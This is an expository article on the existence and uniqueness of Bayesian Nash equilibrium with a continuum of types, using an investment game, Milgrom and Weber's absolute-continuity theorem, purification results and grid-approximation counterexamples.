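# Existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in Bayesian games with a continuum of types and no smoothness assumptions

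## What is a Bayesian game when types fill an interval?

A Bayesian game models a situation where people's choices affect one another and each person knows something the others do not. For example, a firm may know its own costs but not its rival's. Game theorists call this private knowledge a player's type. The standard solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a plan for what to do for every type he might have, and nobody gains by changing his own plan while the others keep to theirs. When a type can be any number in an interval, a plan is a function on that interval, and it becomes harder to determine whether an equilibrium exists and whether there is only one. Calculus can answer these questions if payoffs have derivatives and suitable curvature. A large body of theory instead uses compactness, order and contraction arguments, which do not require calculus.

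The framework goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* (1967) described the obstacle that had held the subject up. Player 1's choice depends on what he believes about player 2's payoffs, on what he believes player 2 believes about player 1's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery at the start of the game that determines every player's type. All players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only his own result. One probability distribution over types, now usually called the common prior, then replaces the endless sequence of beliefs. However, as Hellman and Levy (2017) point out in *Bayesian games with a continuum of states*, Harsanyi's existence theorem covers only games in which everything is finite, including the number of types.

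### The ingredients, and an investment game

Two players are enough to illustrate every definition. Player 1 has a type t₁ and player 2 has a type t₂, both in the interval [0,1]. The prior μ is a joint probability distribution over pairs (t₁, t₂), and both players know it. Its marginal μ₁ is the distribution of player 1's type alone. Each player has a set of actions, and player 1's payoff u₁(a₁, a₂, t₁, t₂) may depend on both actions and both types. The other player's type often matters directly. In an auction for drilling rights, for example, a rival's private estimate of the oil in the ground is evidence of what the rights are worth to every bidder.

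A small investment game can illustrate the theory. Two players each decide whether to invest in a venture. Their types are drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1]. A player of type t who invests gets t − k + b if the other also invests and t − k if not, where k is the cost of investing and b is the bonus when both invest. A player who stays out gets 0.

If k = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a type below 0.2 loses money by investing even when the other player invests, and a type above 0.6 makes money even when investing alone. For types in between, investing is profitable only if the other player also invests. If both types were publicly known to be 0.5, the game would have two equilibria without randomisation. In one, both players invest and earn 0.3 each, and in the other, both stay out because a lone investor would lose 0.1.

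The game closely resembles a model in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information* (Mason and Valentinyi, 2003), which has a continuum of players rather than two. One action has a payoff of 0, and the other has a payoff equal to the player's own type plus a term that depends on the share of players who choose it. That term can rise or fall with the share, so the model also covers ventures that suffer from crowding.

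### Strategies are functions

A pure strategy for player 1 is a function s₁ that assigns an action to each type. Harsanyi described it as a conditional statement of the form "if my type turns out to be this, I do that." Player 1 knows his own type when he acts, but his strategy covers every type because his opponent does not know which one he has and must consider them all.

When a player has k possible types, a strategy is a list of k actions, which can be treated as a point in a finite-dimensional space. With an interval of types, a strategy is instead a function on [0,1]. Su and Xu (2025), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, therefore describe the search for an equilibrium as an infinite-dimensional Nash problem.

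The function has to be measurable, which means roughly that the set of types choosing any reasonable set of actions has a well-defined probability. Hellman and Levy explain that if some players use non-measurable strategies, and we add another player whose payoff is an integral over their actions, the added player has no payoff to maximise because that integral does not exist.

Players may also randomise. A behavioural strategy is a measurable rule that gives each type a probability distribution over actions. A pure strategy is the special case in which each distribution puts all its weight on one action.

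### Payoffs before and after a player learns his type

There are two moments at which one can work out what a strategy is worth. *Ex ante*, nobody has learned a type, and player 1's payoff is an average over everything the lottery might produce:

U₁(s₁, s₂) = ∫ u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂), t₁, t₂) dμ(t₁, t₂).

At the *interim* stage player 1 knows t₁ but not t₂. He updates the prior to a conditional distribution μ(t₂ | t₁), and his payoff from an action a is

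V₁(a, t₁; s₂) = ∫ u₁(a, s₂(t₂), t₁, t₂) dμ(t₂ | t₁).

The ex ante payoff U₁(s₁, s₂) is the average of the interim payoff over player 1's types, that is, the integral of V₁(s₁(t₁), t₁; s₂) with respect to μ₁. When types are independent, as in the investment game, the conditional distribution of t₂ given t₁ is μ₂.

In the investment game, let q be the probability that the opponent invests under his strategy, averaged over his types. A player of type t then has an interim payoff of t − k + bq from investing and 0 from staying out.

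The interim stage is the realistic one, since people generally know their own circumstances when they choose. Harsanyi conceded that the ex ante version is unrealistic because it seems to have a player exist before he knows who he is. He also described an alternative that the economist Reinhard Selten had suggested to him, in which every possible type is a separate person. They all choose actions, and the lottery then selects one person for each role. With a continuum of types, each role has a continuum of people, nearly all of whom never play.

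The ex ante stage is useful because it turns the game into an ordinary one, with one payoff per player for each pair of strategies. This requires the common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) allows players to have different priors, so the ex ante form is unavailable and the existence proof has to use a specially constructed surrogate game.

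### Equilibrium "for almost every type"

A pair of strategies (s₁, s₂) is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if U₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ U₁(s, s₂) for every pure strategy s of player 1, and the matching inequality holds for player 2. This is the ex ante definition in Reny's *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (2011). Reny then states an equivalent interim version, in which, for almost every type t₁, the action s₁(t₁) maximises V₁(a, t₁; s₂) over all available actions a, and likewise for player 2. "Almost every" means all types outside a set of probability zero. Harsanyi had already noted the same equivalence for his own model.

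A strategy is optimal ex ante if and only if almost every type takes a best action. If almost every type does, no other strategy can raise the average payoff over types. If a set of types with positive probability could do better, changing the strategy for those types alone would raise the average, so the original strategy was not optimal.

The second half requires the improved actions to form a measurable function of the type. Su and Xu establish this with a standard result, the measurable maximum theorem. If the interim payoff is continuous in the action and measurable in the type, and the action set is compact (closed and bounded, for a set of numbers), then one can choose a best action for each type so that the resulting function is measurable. The theorem does not use derivatives.

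Some authors, including Su and Xu, require every type to play a best reply. In the investment game, this difference in definition is harmless. Suppose that, starting from an equilibrium, a player of type exactly 0.9 switches to a worse action. A uniform draw equals 0.9 with probability zero, so neither the opponent's expected payoff nor the deviating player's own ex ante payoff changes. The same is true if all the rational types in [0,1] switch, because together they also have probability zero. Such changes do not affect the ex ante inequality, so Reny treats best replies as fixed only up to sets of probability zero.

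### Best replies and fixed points

A best reply to s₂ is a strategy s₁ that gives player 1 the highest ex ante payoff against s₂, or equivalently one that gives almost every type its highest interim payoff. There may be several best replies, since a type can be indifferent between two actions. The best-reply map takes a pair of strategies (s₁, s₂) and returns all pairs in which player 1 replies optimally to s₂ and player 2 replies optimally to s₁. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, meaning a pair that belongs to its own image. Nearly every existence proof in the field uses this restatement, because many theorems give conditions under which a map must have a fixed point. These theorems take more care to apply when strategies are functions rather than finite lists of numbers, and Nash's original argument does not carry over directly.

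In the investment game, the map is simple enough to draw because the best reply to any strategy is a cutoff. A player of type t expects t − k + bq from investing. This rises with t, so he should invest exactly when t is above k − bq. For example, if the opponent invests only when his type lies between 0.2 and 0.5, then q = 0.3 and the best reply is to invest above 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48. Mason and Valentinyi prove the same property for their model with independent types. The property can fail when types are correlated, because a higher type may then expect less investment from the others, which can outweigh the advantage of the higher type.

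So only cutoffs matter. If the opponent invests above x, he invests with probability 1 − x, and the best reply is to invest above

β(x) = k − b(1 − x),

replaced by 0 if the formula falls below 0 and by 1 if it rises above 1. The correction covers the cases in which every type wants to invest, or none does. With k = 0.6 and b = 0.4 it never comes into play, because β(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x stays between 0.2 and 0.6.

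If both players use the same cutoff x, equilibrium requires x = β(x). Solving x = 0.2 + 0.4x gives 0.6x = 0.2, so x = 1/3. In general the solution is (k − b)/(1 − b), if b is below 1 and the solution lies between 0 and 1.

To check it, suppose the opponent invests when his type is above 1/3. He then invests with probability 2/3, and the expected bonus is 0.4 × 2/3, about 0.267. A player of type t expects t − 0.6 + 0.267 from investing, which is t − 1/3. Type 0.5 gains about 0.167 by investing, and type 0.2 would lose about 0.133. Type 1/3 is indifferent, and his choice does not matter because that single type has probability zero.

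The ex ante view gives the same answer. Against an opponent with cutoff 1/3, a player with cutoff c earns on average

2/9 − (c − 1/3)²/2.

This average is largest at c = 1/3. A player who invests only when he would profit alone uses c = 0.6, which lowers the average from about 0.222 to about 0.187. Both players using the cutoff 1/3 is the only equilibrium, apart from changes on sets of probability zero, because a change in the other player's cutoff produces a smaller change in β.

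### What "no smoothness" covers

The calculus approach assumes that payoffs are differentiable and concave in a player's own action. Su and Xu give a recent example. Their players choose from convex sets, so any weighted average of two available actions is also available. The gradient of each payoff is continuous in the actions, and each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own action, meaning that the marginal payoff falls at no less than some fixed positive rate as the action rises. Every type then has exactly one best action, and a change in the rivals' behaviour moves it by at most a fixed multiple of that change. If the multiple is small enough, a single argument proves both existence and uniqueness.

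The investment game already falls outside these conditions. Its players have only two actions, "invest" and "stay out", so there is no derivative with respect to the action. A richer action set does not always help. Suppose a player buys an amount a between 0 and 1 of a service worth t per unit to him, and the seller charges 1 per unit up to one half and nothing for the rest. Leaving the other player aside, his payoff is ta − min(a, 1/2). For any type strictly between 0 and 1, this falls until a = 1/2 and then rises, so the kink is the worst choice. No action satisfies the first-order condition, which requires the derivative to be zero at an interior optimum. The best action is 0 for types below 1/2 and 1 for types above it. Because it jumps at t = 1/2, no differential equation describes it across the whole interval of types.

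Differential equations can be awkward even where they are available. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, notes that computing equilibria of auctions with asymmetric bidders means solving a system of nonlinear differential equations with two boundary points, which can behave pathologically. Her method instead builds the equilibrium from games with finitely many actions.

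Reny's conditions are representative of the assumptions that remain without smoothness. Each player's action set is a compact metric space, and payoffs are bounded, measurable in actions and types together, and continuous in actions for each fixed combination of types. Boundedness and measurability ensure that expected payoffs exist, and continuity on a compact set ensures that a best action exists. Finite action sets meet the continuity condition automatically. Payoffs need not be continuous in types, so a payoff may jump when a type crosses some threshold. *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games* (Mason and Valentinyi, 2007) initially assumes a little less, only that payoffs are upper semicontinuous in the player's own action. The payoff at a point may then exceed its values nearby but may not drop below their limit, which is enough for a maximum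 to exist. Auctions with a continuum of bids fail Reny's continuity condition, since a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win.

Hellman and Levy use "smooth" to mean a measurability condition on what the players commonly know, so a game can be smooth in their sense even if its payoffs have no derivatives anywhere.

The remaining standard assumption is that each player's type distribution is atomless, meaning that no single type has positive probability. In the investment game, this makes the probability of investing change gradually with the cutoff x. Raising x from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers that probability by 0.01. If type 0.305 had probability 0.25, the same change would lower the probability of investing by at least 0.25, and the opponent's best-reply cutoff would jump by at least 0.1.

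## Why does Nash's existence proof not carry over directly?

In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof finds a fixed point of the best-reply map, using facts about finite lists of probabilities. Not all of these facts hold when strategies are functions on an interval of types. Some notions of closeness for such functions keep payoffs continuous and others keep the set of strategies compact, but in general none does both.

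### The argument for finite games

Suppose everyone knows that both types in the investment game are 0.5. If the opponent invests with probability p, the payoff from investing is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4p = 0.4p − 0.1. A player should invest when p is above 1/4 and stay out when p is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4 he is indifferent, so every probability from 0 to 1 is a best reply. The graph of best replies is flat at 0 below 1/4, vertical at 1/4 and flat at 1 above 1/4. It meets the diagonal at 0, 1/4 and 1. The points at 0 and 1 are the equilibria without randomisation. At 1/4 each player randomises, which keeps the other indifferent.

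For a general finite game, Nash's proof needs the following facts:

- The set of mixed strategies is compact and convex, since an average of two lists of probabilities is again a list of probabilities.
- Expected payoffs are jointly continuous, meaning that they change little when all players change their probabilities a little at the same time.
- A player's payoff is linear in his own probabilities. If two mixtures are both best replies, so is any average of them, and the set of best replies is convex.

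MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solution Concepts* (2024) uses compactness and continuity, through Berge's maximum theorem, to show that best replies exist and that the best-reply map has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if rₙ is a best reply to sₙ for every n, and rₙ and sₙ converge to r and s, then r is a best reply to s.

The last step uses Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem. Let X be a nonempty, compact and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and let F assign to each point x of X a nonempty convex subset F(x) of X. If F has a closed graph, some point x belongs to F(x). In the example, the vertical segment at 1/4 gives F convex values and a closed graph.

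The argument also covers games with finitely many types, because strategies are then still finite lists.

### Two notions of closeness

In the investment game with an interval of types, a behavioural strategy is a function h, where h(t) is the probability that type t invests. The most obvious distance between two strategies h and h′ is the average of |h(t) − h′(t)| over types. Payoffs are continuous in this distance, because if one player's strategy moves by a distance d, his overall probability of investing changes by at most d, and the other player's expected payoff changes by at most 0.4d.

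However, the set of strategies is not compact in this distance. Write each type as a binary fraction and let hₙ be the strategy of investing exactly when the nth digit is 1. Any two of these strategies disagree for half of all types, so they are 1/2 apart. The sequence h₁, h₂, h₃, … therefore has no convergent subsequence, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

Weak convergence requires only that averages converge. A sequence hₙ converges weakly to h if the integral of f(t)hₙ(t) converges to the integral of f(t)h(t) for every integrable function f of the type. Under weak convergence, the digit strategies have a limit, in which every type invests with probability 1/2, because about half the types in any fixed range invest when n is large. Stinchcombe (2011), in *Correlated equilibrium existence for infinite games with type-dependent strategies*, defines the corresponding convergence for any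 compact action set, using test functions that are integrable in the type and continuous in the action. He cites a proof by Kevin Cotter that the set of behavioural strategies is compact under this convergence.

With the opponent's strategy fixed, a player's payoff is continuous under weak convergence, so he has a best reply. But the payoff need not be continuous when both strategies vary. If types are independent, the probability that both players invest is the product of their separate probabilities, so it converges when those probabilities converge. If both players observe the same number t, it is the integral of h₁(t)h₂(t), where hᵢ(t) is the probability that player i invests at t. Suppose both invest exactly when the nth binary digit of t is 1. They then invest together with probability 1/2 for every n. In the weak limit, each invests independently with probability 1/2 at every t, so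 they invest together with probability 1/4. When payoffs jump in this way, the graph of best replies need not be closed, and Nash's fixed-point argument no longer applies.

### Milgrom and Weber's repair

Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, found a condition on the prior that restores joint continuity. They consider finitely many players whose type sets are complete separable metric spaces, such as intervals. Action sets are compact metric spaces, and payoffs are bounded and measurable. Their theorem has two conditions.

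Payoffs are *equicontinuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a set E of type profiles with prior probability above 1 − ε on which payoffs are equally continuous in actions. That is, for any tolerance there is a single δ such that, for every type profile in E, changing the action profile by less than δ changes payoffs by less than the tolerance.

Information is *absolutely continuous* if the prior μ has a density q relative to the product of its marginals. With two players, this means dμ(t₁, t₂) = q(t₁, t₂) dμ₁(t₁) dμ₂(t₂).

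**Theorem (Milgrom and Weber).** If payoffs are equicontinuous and information is absolutely continuous, the game has an equilibrium in distributional strategies.

A distributional strategy for player 1 is a joint probability distribution σ₁ over his types and actions whose type marginal is μ₁. In the investment game, the strategy with cutoff 1/3 becomes the distribution that spreads probability 2/3 evenly over the pairs (t, invest) with t above 1/3, and probability 1/3 evenly over the pairs (t, stay out) with t below 1/3. Every behavioural strategy gives a distributional one, and conditioning σ₁ on the type recovers a behavioural strategy that is unique except on a set of types of probability zero.

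The proof starts from the set of these distributions. The set is convex because the average of two distributions with type marginal μ₁ has the same marginal. For example, if we average the strategies with cutoffs 1/3 and 1/2, types between the cutoffs invest with probability 1/2. The set is also compact under weak convergence, which means that the integral of every bounded continuous function of type and action converges. Compactness follows from Prokhorov's theorem and uses the compactness of the action set.

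Absolute continuity enters when one writes down the payoff:

U₁(σ₁, σ₂) = ∫ u₁(a₁, a₂, t₁, t₂) q(t₁, t₂) dσ₁(t₁, a₁) dσ₂(t₂, a₂).

The two strategies now appear as a product, as they would if the types were independent. The correlation is now in the payoff, which is u₁q instead of u₁. He, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games*, call u₁q the density-weighted payoff. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, describe the condition as a way to analyse a game with correlated types as one with independent types.

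For example, let each type be uniform on [0,1] with joint density q = 1 + (2t₁ − 1)(2t₂ − 1), so that high types tend to occur together. If player 2 invests when t₂ > 1/3, player 1 believes that player 2 invests with probability 8/9 when t₁ = 1 and 4/9 when t₁ = 0. We can instead treat the types as independent and multiply every payoff by q, which is 1.5 at t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0.75. Each type of player 1 ranks his actions the same way in both games.

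If σ₁ⁿ and σ₂ⁿ converge weakly to σ₁ and σ₂, their products converge weakly to the product of the limits. This alone does not make expected payoffs jointly continuous, because weak convergence guarantees convergence of integrals only for continuous functions, and u₁q is continuous in actions but may jump in types. Equicontinuity lets us replace u₁q by a continuous function that agrees with it for all actions at once, except on a set of type profiles with small probability. That set contributes little to the payoff under any strategies, since every distributional strategy of a player has the same type marginal. Expected payoffs are therefore jointly continuous.

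The rest of the proof follows Nash's. U₁ is linear in σ₁, so the set of best replies is convex. Compactness and joint continuity give the best-reply correspondence a closed graph. The strategies lie in an infinite-dimensional space, so the final step uses Irving Glicksberg's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to compact convex sets in locally convex spaces, such as the space of measures under weak convergence.

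### How much the two conditions demand

Equicontinuity is a mild condition. It holds automatically when action sets are finite, because distinct actions are some minimum distance apart and a small enough δ allows no change of action. It also holds whenever action sets are compact and payoffs are measurable in types and continuous in actions. Each type profile then determines a continuous function of the actions. Outside a set of type profiles with small probability, these functions lie in a compact family, which is therefore equicontinuous.

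The condition on information allows types to be quite correlated. *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* (2021) applies the theorem to students whose types are drawn without replacement, so no two students have the same type. This is equivalent to drawing types independently and discarding draws with repeats, so the joint distribution has a density relative to independent draws. For example, with two students and ten equally likely types, the density is 10/9 for pairs of different types and 0 for pairs of equal types. The paper adds that a small modification of the best-reply map gives a symmetric equilibrium.

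The condition always holds when there are only countably many types. If a pair (t₁, t₂) has positive probability, so do t₁ and t₂ separately, and dividing the pair's probability by the product of theirs gives the density. He and colleagues also point out that the condition does not restrict how the components of one player's type depend on each other. It does rule out perfect correlation between different players' types when those types are atomless.

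### Balder's version with behavioural strategies

Erik Balder's *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* (1988) reworks the proof so that it needs no notion of distance between types. It uses behavioural strategies and a theory of weak convergence for transition probabilities, which assign a distribution over actions to each type. The test functions in this theory need only be measurable in the type, so the proof no longer has to replace u₁q by a function continuous in types. Type sets can be arbitrary measurable spaces, and payoffs need only be continuous in actions and bounded in absolute value by an integrable function of the type profile.

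Balder's paper also contains a new result on products of transition probabilities, which requires absolute continuity. Suppose the test function has the form f(t₁)g(t₂)φ(a₁)ψ(a₂). With independent types, its integral splits into one factor for each player, and each factor converges. Sums of such functions approximate every density-weighted payoff, so the payoffs converge too. If both players observe the same t, the integral does not split. Balder therefore kept this condition on information, as both Stinchcombe and Greinecker and colleagues remark, but generalised almost everything else in Milgrom and Weber's model.

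In the density trick, each player's density multiplies only his own payoff, so the players can have different densities. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* uses this to construct a surrogate game whose common prior is a product distribution. The players' differing beliefs enter as weights on their own payoffs, and Balder's theorem then gives an equilibrium.

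### When can players do without randomising?

These theorems allow every type to randomise, which many economists find implausible as a description of behaviour. A pure equilibrium would avoid this problem. Radner and Rosenthal's *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (1982) proves that one exists if there are finitely many players and moves, and if each player's information is atomless and independent of the other players' information and payoffs. Milgrom and Weber's purification theorem allows an underlying state with finitely many values, such as a boom and a slump, and requires types to be independent only once the state is fixed. A player's payoff may depend on all actions, the state and his own type, but not directly on other players' types.

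In this model the other players care only about how often a player takes each action in each state, and a pure strategy can reproduce the frequencies of a mixed one. Suppose a player's type has density 2t in a boom and 2(1 − t) in a slump, and that every type invests with probability 1/2. If he instead invests exactly when his type lies between 1/4 and 3/4, he still invests with probability 1/2 in both states. Investing only when his type exceeds 1/2 would not work, because he would then invest with probability 3/4 in a boom and 1/4 in a slump.

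Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, trace the general result to a theorem that Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz published in 1951. Given finitely many atomless measures on the types and a randomised rule over finitely many actions, there is a pure rule that gives each action the same total weight as the randomised rule does under every measure. The proof uses Lyapunov's theorem, which implies that the vectors of values that finitely many atomless measures assign to sets of types form a convex set.

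Khan and colleagues apply the theorem to a longer list of measures and obtain a pure strategy with the same expected payoff and the same action frequencies in each state. Almost every type also takes an action to which its original mixture gave positive probability. In equilibrium a type randomises only among its best actions, so the pure strategy also selects best actions and the new profile is an equilibrium. Milgrom and Weber had attributed the property about positive-probability actions to the 1951 work, but Khan and colleagues found no proof of it there and supplied one. They assign an artificial payoff of 1 to actions outside a type's mixture and 0 to the rest. The mixture has an expected artificial payoff of 0, so the matching pure strategy must too, and almost no type can use an action outside its mixture.

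Outside equilibrium, two strategies with the same action frequencies can have different average payoffs. For example, suppose a single player chooses between 0 and 1. Action 1 always gives a payoff of 0, while action 0 gives a payoff of 1 to types below 1/2 and 0 to the rest. If every type randomises equally, the average payoff is 1/4. If types below 1/2 choose action 1 and the others choose action 0, the frequencies are the same but the average payoff is 0.

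#### Correlated types

Radner and Rosenthal also gave examples in which their assumptions fail. In one, as Stinchcombe describes it, types are uniform on a triangle and almost every type randomises in the only equilibrium. Matching pennies shows why this can happen. Each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Types do not affect payoffs. Suppose the types are uniform on the triangle 0 ≤ t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ 1. Player 1 then believes that t₂ is uniform on the interval from t₁ to 1.

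Either player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a coin, so both earn 0 in any equilibrium. If, for a set of values of t₁ with positive probability, player 2's types between t₁ and 1 chose heads more often than tails, player 1 could profit by choosing heads at those values. Player 2 must therefore choose heads half the time on the interval from t₁ to 1, whatever t₁ is. By subtraction, he must do so on every interval of types, so almost every type of player 2 tosses a coin. The same argument applies to player 1.

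The prior here has a density relative to the product of its marginals, so the existence theorem applies. Purification fails because player 1 has a different belief for each type. A pure strategy for player 2 would have to give heads and tails equal probability under a continuum of beliefs, and the 1951 theorem applies only to finitely many measures. Approximate purification is still possible. If both players alternate between heads and tails on strips of types of width 0.001, neither can gain more than 0.004 by deviating. Milgrom and Weber have a theorem on approximate equilibria in pure strategies, and Stinchcombe notes that atomless conditional beliefs are enough for approximate purification.

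#### An interval of actions

Independent types do not guarantee a pure equilibrium when players have a continuum of actions. In *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria*, Khan, Rath and Sun (1999) constructed a two-player game with actions in [−1,1]. According to He and colleagues, the types are independent and uniform on [0,1], payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff depends only on his own type and the actions. The game must have a behavioural equilibrium, but it has no pure one.

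Some mixed strategies cannot be replaced by a pure strategy in which each type uses one of the actions it was mixing over and the distribution of actions stays the same. Suppose a player's type t is uniform on [0,1] and he chooses t or −t with equal probability, so that his action is uniform on [−1,1]. In such a pure strategy, a set S of types would choose t and the rest would choose −t. S would have to occupy exactly half of every interval in [0,1], and therefore half of every measurable set, including S itself. This is possible only if S has probability zero, but S must have probability 1/2.

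The problem disappears if the player also observes a second number that is independent of everything else and does not affect payoffs, because the player can then choose t when that number is above 1/2 and −t otherwise. This idea underlies a general condition from He and colleagues, which requires the density-weighted payoff to be a finite sum of terms, each the product of a part that depends on the actions and a part that does not. The part that depends on the actions may use only a coarser version of the player's information, so that within any group of types with positive probability, the player has extra information to randomise with. He and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium then exists, even with correlated types and payoffs that depend on other players' types, and that theirs is the weakest regularity condition that guarantees this across their general class of games.

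Khan and Zhang (2014), in *On the existence of pure-strategy equilibria in games with private information*, impose the extra richness on the type spaces instead. When action sets are uncountable, every game in their class has a pure equilibrium exactly when the type spaces are saturated. Saturated spaces are much richer than the ordinary interval [0,1], which is not saturated. Stinchcombe reports that exact purification is possible with countable action sets and independent atomless types, so the same difficulty does not arise there.

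### Signals that several players observe

Stinchcombe's main objection is that absolute continuity, which the existence theorem requires, rules out any continuously distributed signal that two players both observe. Suppose two firms each see the price of steel, which is uniform on [0,1], along with their own private costs. Under the prior, the two firms see the same price with probability one. If each firm's information is instead drawn independently from its marginal distribution, the two prices coincide with probability zero. The prior therefore has no density with respect to the product of the marginals, because a density cannot give positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the product distribution.

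This is a serious restriction in economics. Stinchcombe's example is competition between firms that choose quantities, where one would expect the firms' costs and demand signals to depend on the same input prices, technological knowledge and other market information. He described the existence of equilibrium in such games as an open question. He reports that his companion paper on the resulting discontinuities, *Balance and discontinuities in infinite games with type-dependent strategies* (2011), shows that joint continuity fails for generic payoffs whenever two or more players can infer the value of the same continuously distributed variable.

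An equilibrium can exist even when continuity fails. If every player sees the price of steel and their remaining information has a density, one can fix the price, apply the theorem to the game that remains, and combine the equilibria for different prices into measurable strategies. The problem is harder when different groups of players share different signals, and some games that violate the condition have no equilibrium, even with finitely many actions.

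Similar restrictions arise in games with several stages. Greinecker and colleagues assume that each signal a player receives has a density that varies continuously with past actions. This gives existence with a continuum of actions, but it excludes games in which players observe those actions exactly. Each observed action would need a signal with positive probability under the same distribution, and a distribution can have only countably many such signals.

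### The shape and number of equilibria

A fixed-point theorem shows that at least one equilibrium exists, but not how many there are. In the investment game with k = 1.1 and b = 1.2, everyone investing is an equilibrium, because even type 0 earns 0.1. Nobody investing is also an equilibrium, because even type 1 would lose 0.1 by investing alone. A third equilibrium has a cutoff of 1/2, since type 1/2 expects 0.5 − 1.1 + 0.6 = 0 from investing. Milgrom and Weber's conditions hold for this game and for the earlier one with k = 0.6 and b = 0.4, which has only one equilibrium.

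The theorem also does not describe the form of equilibrium strategies. Purification can remove randomness without producing a sensible pattern. For example, the strategy of investing only when the type lies between 1/4 and 3/4 is pure and has the required frequencies in both states, yet the highest types do not invest. In most applications, we want to know whether firms with lower costs produce more or bidders with higher values bid more, and weak compactness and convexity are not enough to determine this.

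## Does a finer and finer grid of types lead to the right answer?

Numerical methods usually replace the continuum of types with a finite grid, find an equilibrium of the resulting finite game, which exists by Nash's theorem, and repeat with finer and finer grids. This procedure does not by itself prove that the continuum game has an equilibrium, because the grid equilibria can converge to strategies that are not an equilibrium of that game. A grid can also have several equilibria when the continuum game has only one, and a continuum game can have equilibria that no sequence of grid equilibria approaches.

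### Coordination that vanishes in the limit

The standard example goes back to Milgrom and Weber and to Cotter. In Stinchcombe's version, two players observe the same number t, uniform on [0,1], and each chooses L or R. Each earns 10 if both choose L, 2 if both choose R, and 0 if their choices differ. The number t does not affect payoffs, but the players can use it to coordinate.

Divide [0,1] into 2ⁿ equal intervals, and suppose that the players learn only which interval contains t. In one equilibrium, both choose L on the first interval, R on the second, and keep alternating. Each player knows what the other will do, and matching gives a payoff of 10 or 2, while failing to match gives 0. These strategies would still be an equilibrium if the players saw t exactly. The players choose L on half of the intervals and R on the other half, so each gets 10/2 + 2/2 = 6 on average, whatever n is.

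As n grows, each strategy converges weakly to a fair coin toss, like the digit strategies in the investment game. The two tosses are independent, so in the limit the players match on L with probability 1/4 and on R with probability 1/4, and each has an expected payoff of 10/4 + 2/4 = 3. This limit is not an equilibrium, because against a fair coin toss L gives 5 and R gives 1, so every type should choose L.

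Always choosing L earns 5 against the alternating strategy for every n, which is less than the 6 from following that strategy, so nobody deviates. In the limit this deviation still earns 5, but following the limiting strategy earns only 3. The payoff drops because weak convergence applies to each player's strategy separately and does not preserve the correlation between their actions.

The joint distribution of the type and both actions also converges. In the limit, at each value of t, the players both choose L with probability 1/2 and otherwise both choose R, which gives each an expected payoff of 6. They could produce this outcome by watching a public coin toss, but not with strategies that depend only on t and randomise independently. Each would have to choose L with probability 1/2 at almost every t, and their choices would then differ half the time.

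Stinchcombe uses the example to correct Cotter's argument that correlated equilibria for finer and finer grids converge to a correlated equilibrium of the continuum game. In these equilibria, a device draws a pair of complete strategies at random and recommends one to each player. Along the alternating sequence, the recommended strategies converge weakly to the pair of fair coins, so the limiting device would have to recommend that pair with certainty. A device that always recommends the same pair is a correlated equilibrium only if the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and the pair of fair coins is not one.

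Stinchcombe repairs the argument with nonstandard analysis, which extends the real numbers to include infinitely small ones. Each player receives an additional signal, the cell of an infinitely fine grid that contains his type. This signal preserves the coordination, and he proves that it reveals nothing further to a player about the others' information. He concludes that a correlated equilibrium exists in every game with compact action sets and integrable payoffs that are measurable in types and continuous in actions.

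### Communication equilibrium

If limits of equilibria need not be equilibria, one can look for a weaker concept that includes them. Carbonell-Nicolau (2021), in *Equilibria in infinite games of incomplete information*, finds that communication equilibrium, which Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed for finite games, is such a concept.

Imagine a mediator who asks each player to report his type. The mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution m(a₁, a₂ | t₁, t₂) that depends on both reports, and privately recommends to each player his own action. A player can lie about his type, disobey the recommendation, or do both. The rule m is a communication equilibrium if nobody gains from any such combination while the others are honest and obedient. For player 1, this means that

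∫∫ u₁(a₁, a₂, t₁, t₂) m(da | t₁, t₂) dμ(t₁, t₂) ≥ ∫∫ u₁(d(t₁, a₁), a₂, t₁, t₂) m(da | g(t₁), t₂) dμ(t₁, t₂)

for every rule g that replaces his true type with a false report and every rule d that replaces the recommended action with another. Every Bayesian Nash equilibrium gives a communication equilibrium, because the mediator can simply carry out the equilibrium strategies on the players' behalf. In the coordination game, a mediator who ignores the reports and tosses one coin to choose between (L, L) and (R, R) is also a communication equilibrium. It is worth 6 to each player, like the alternating strategies.

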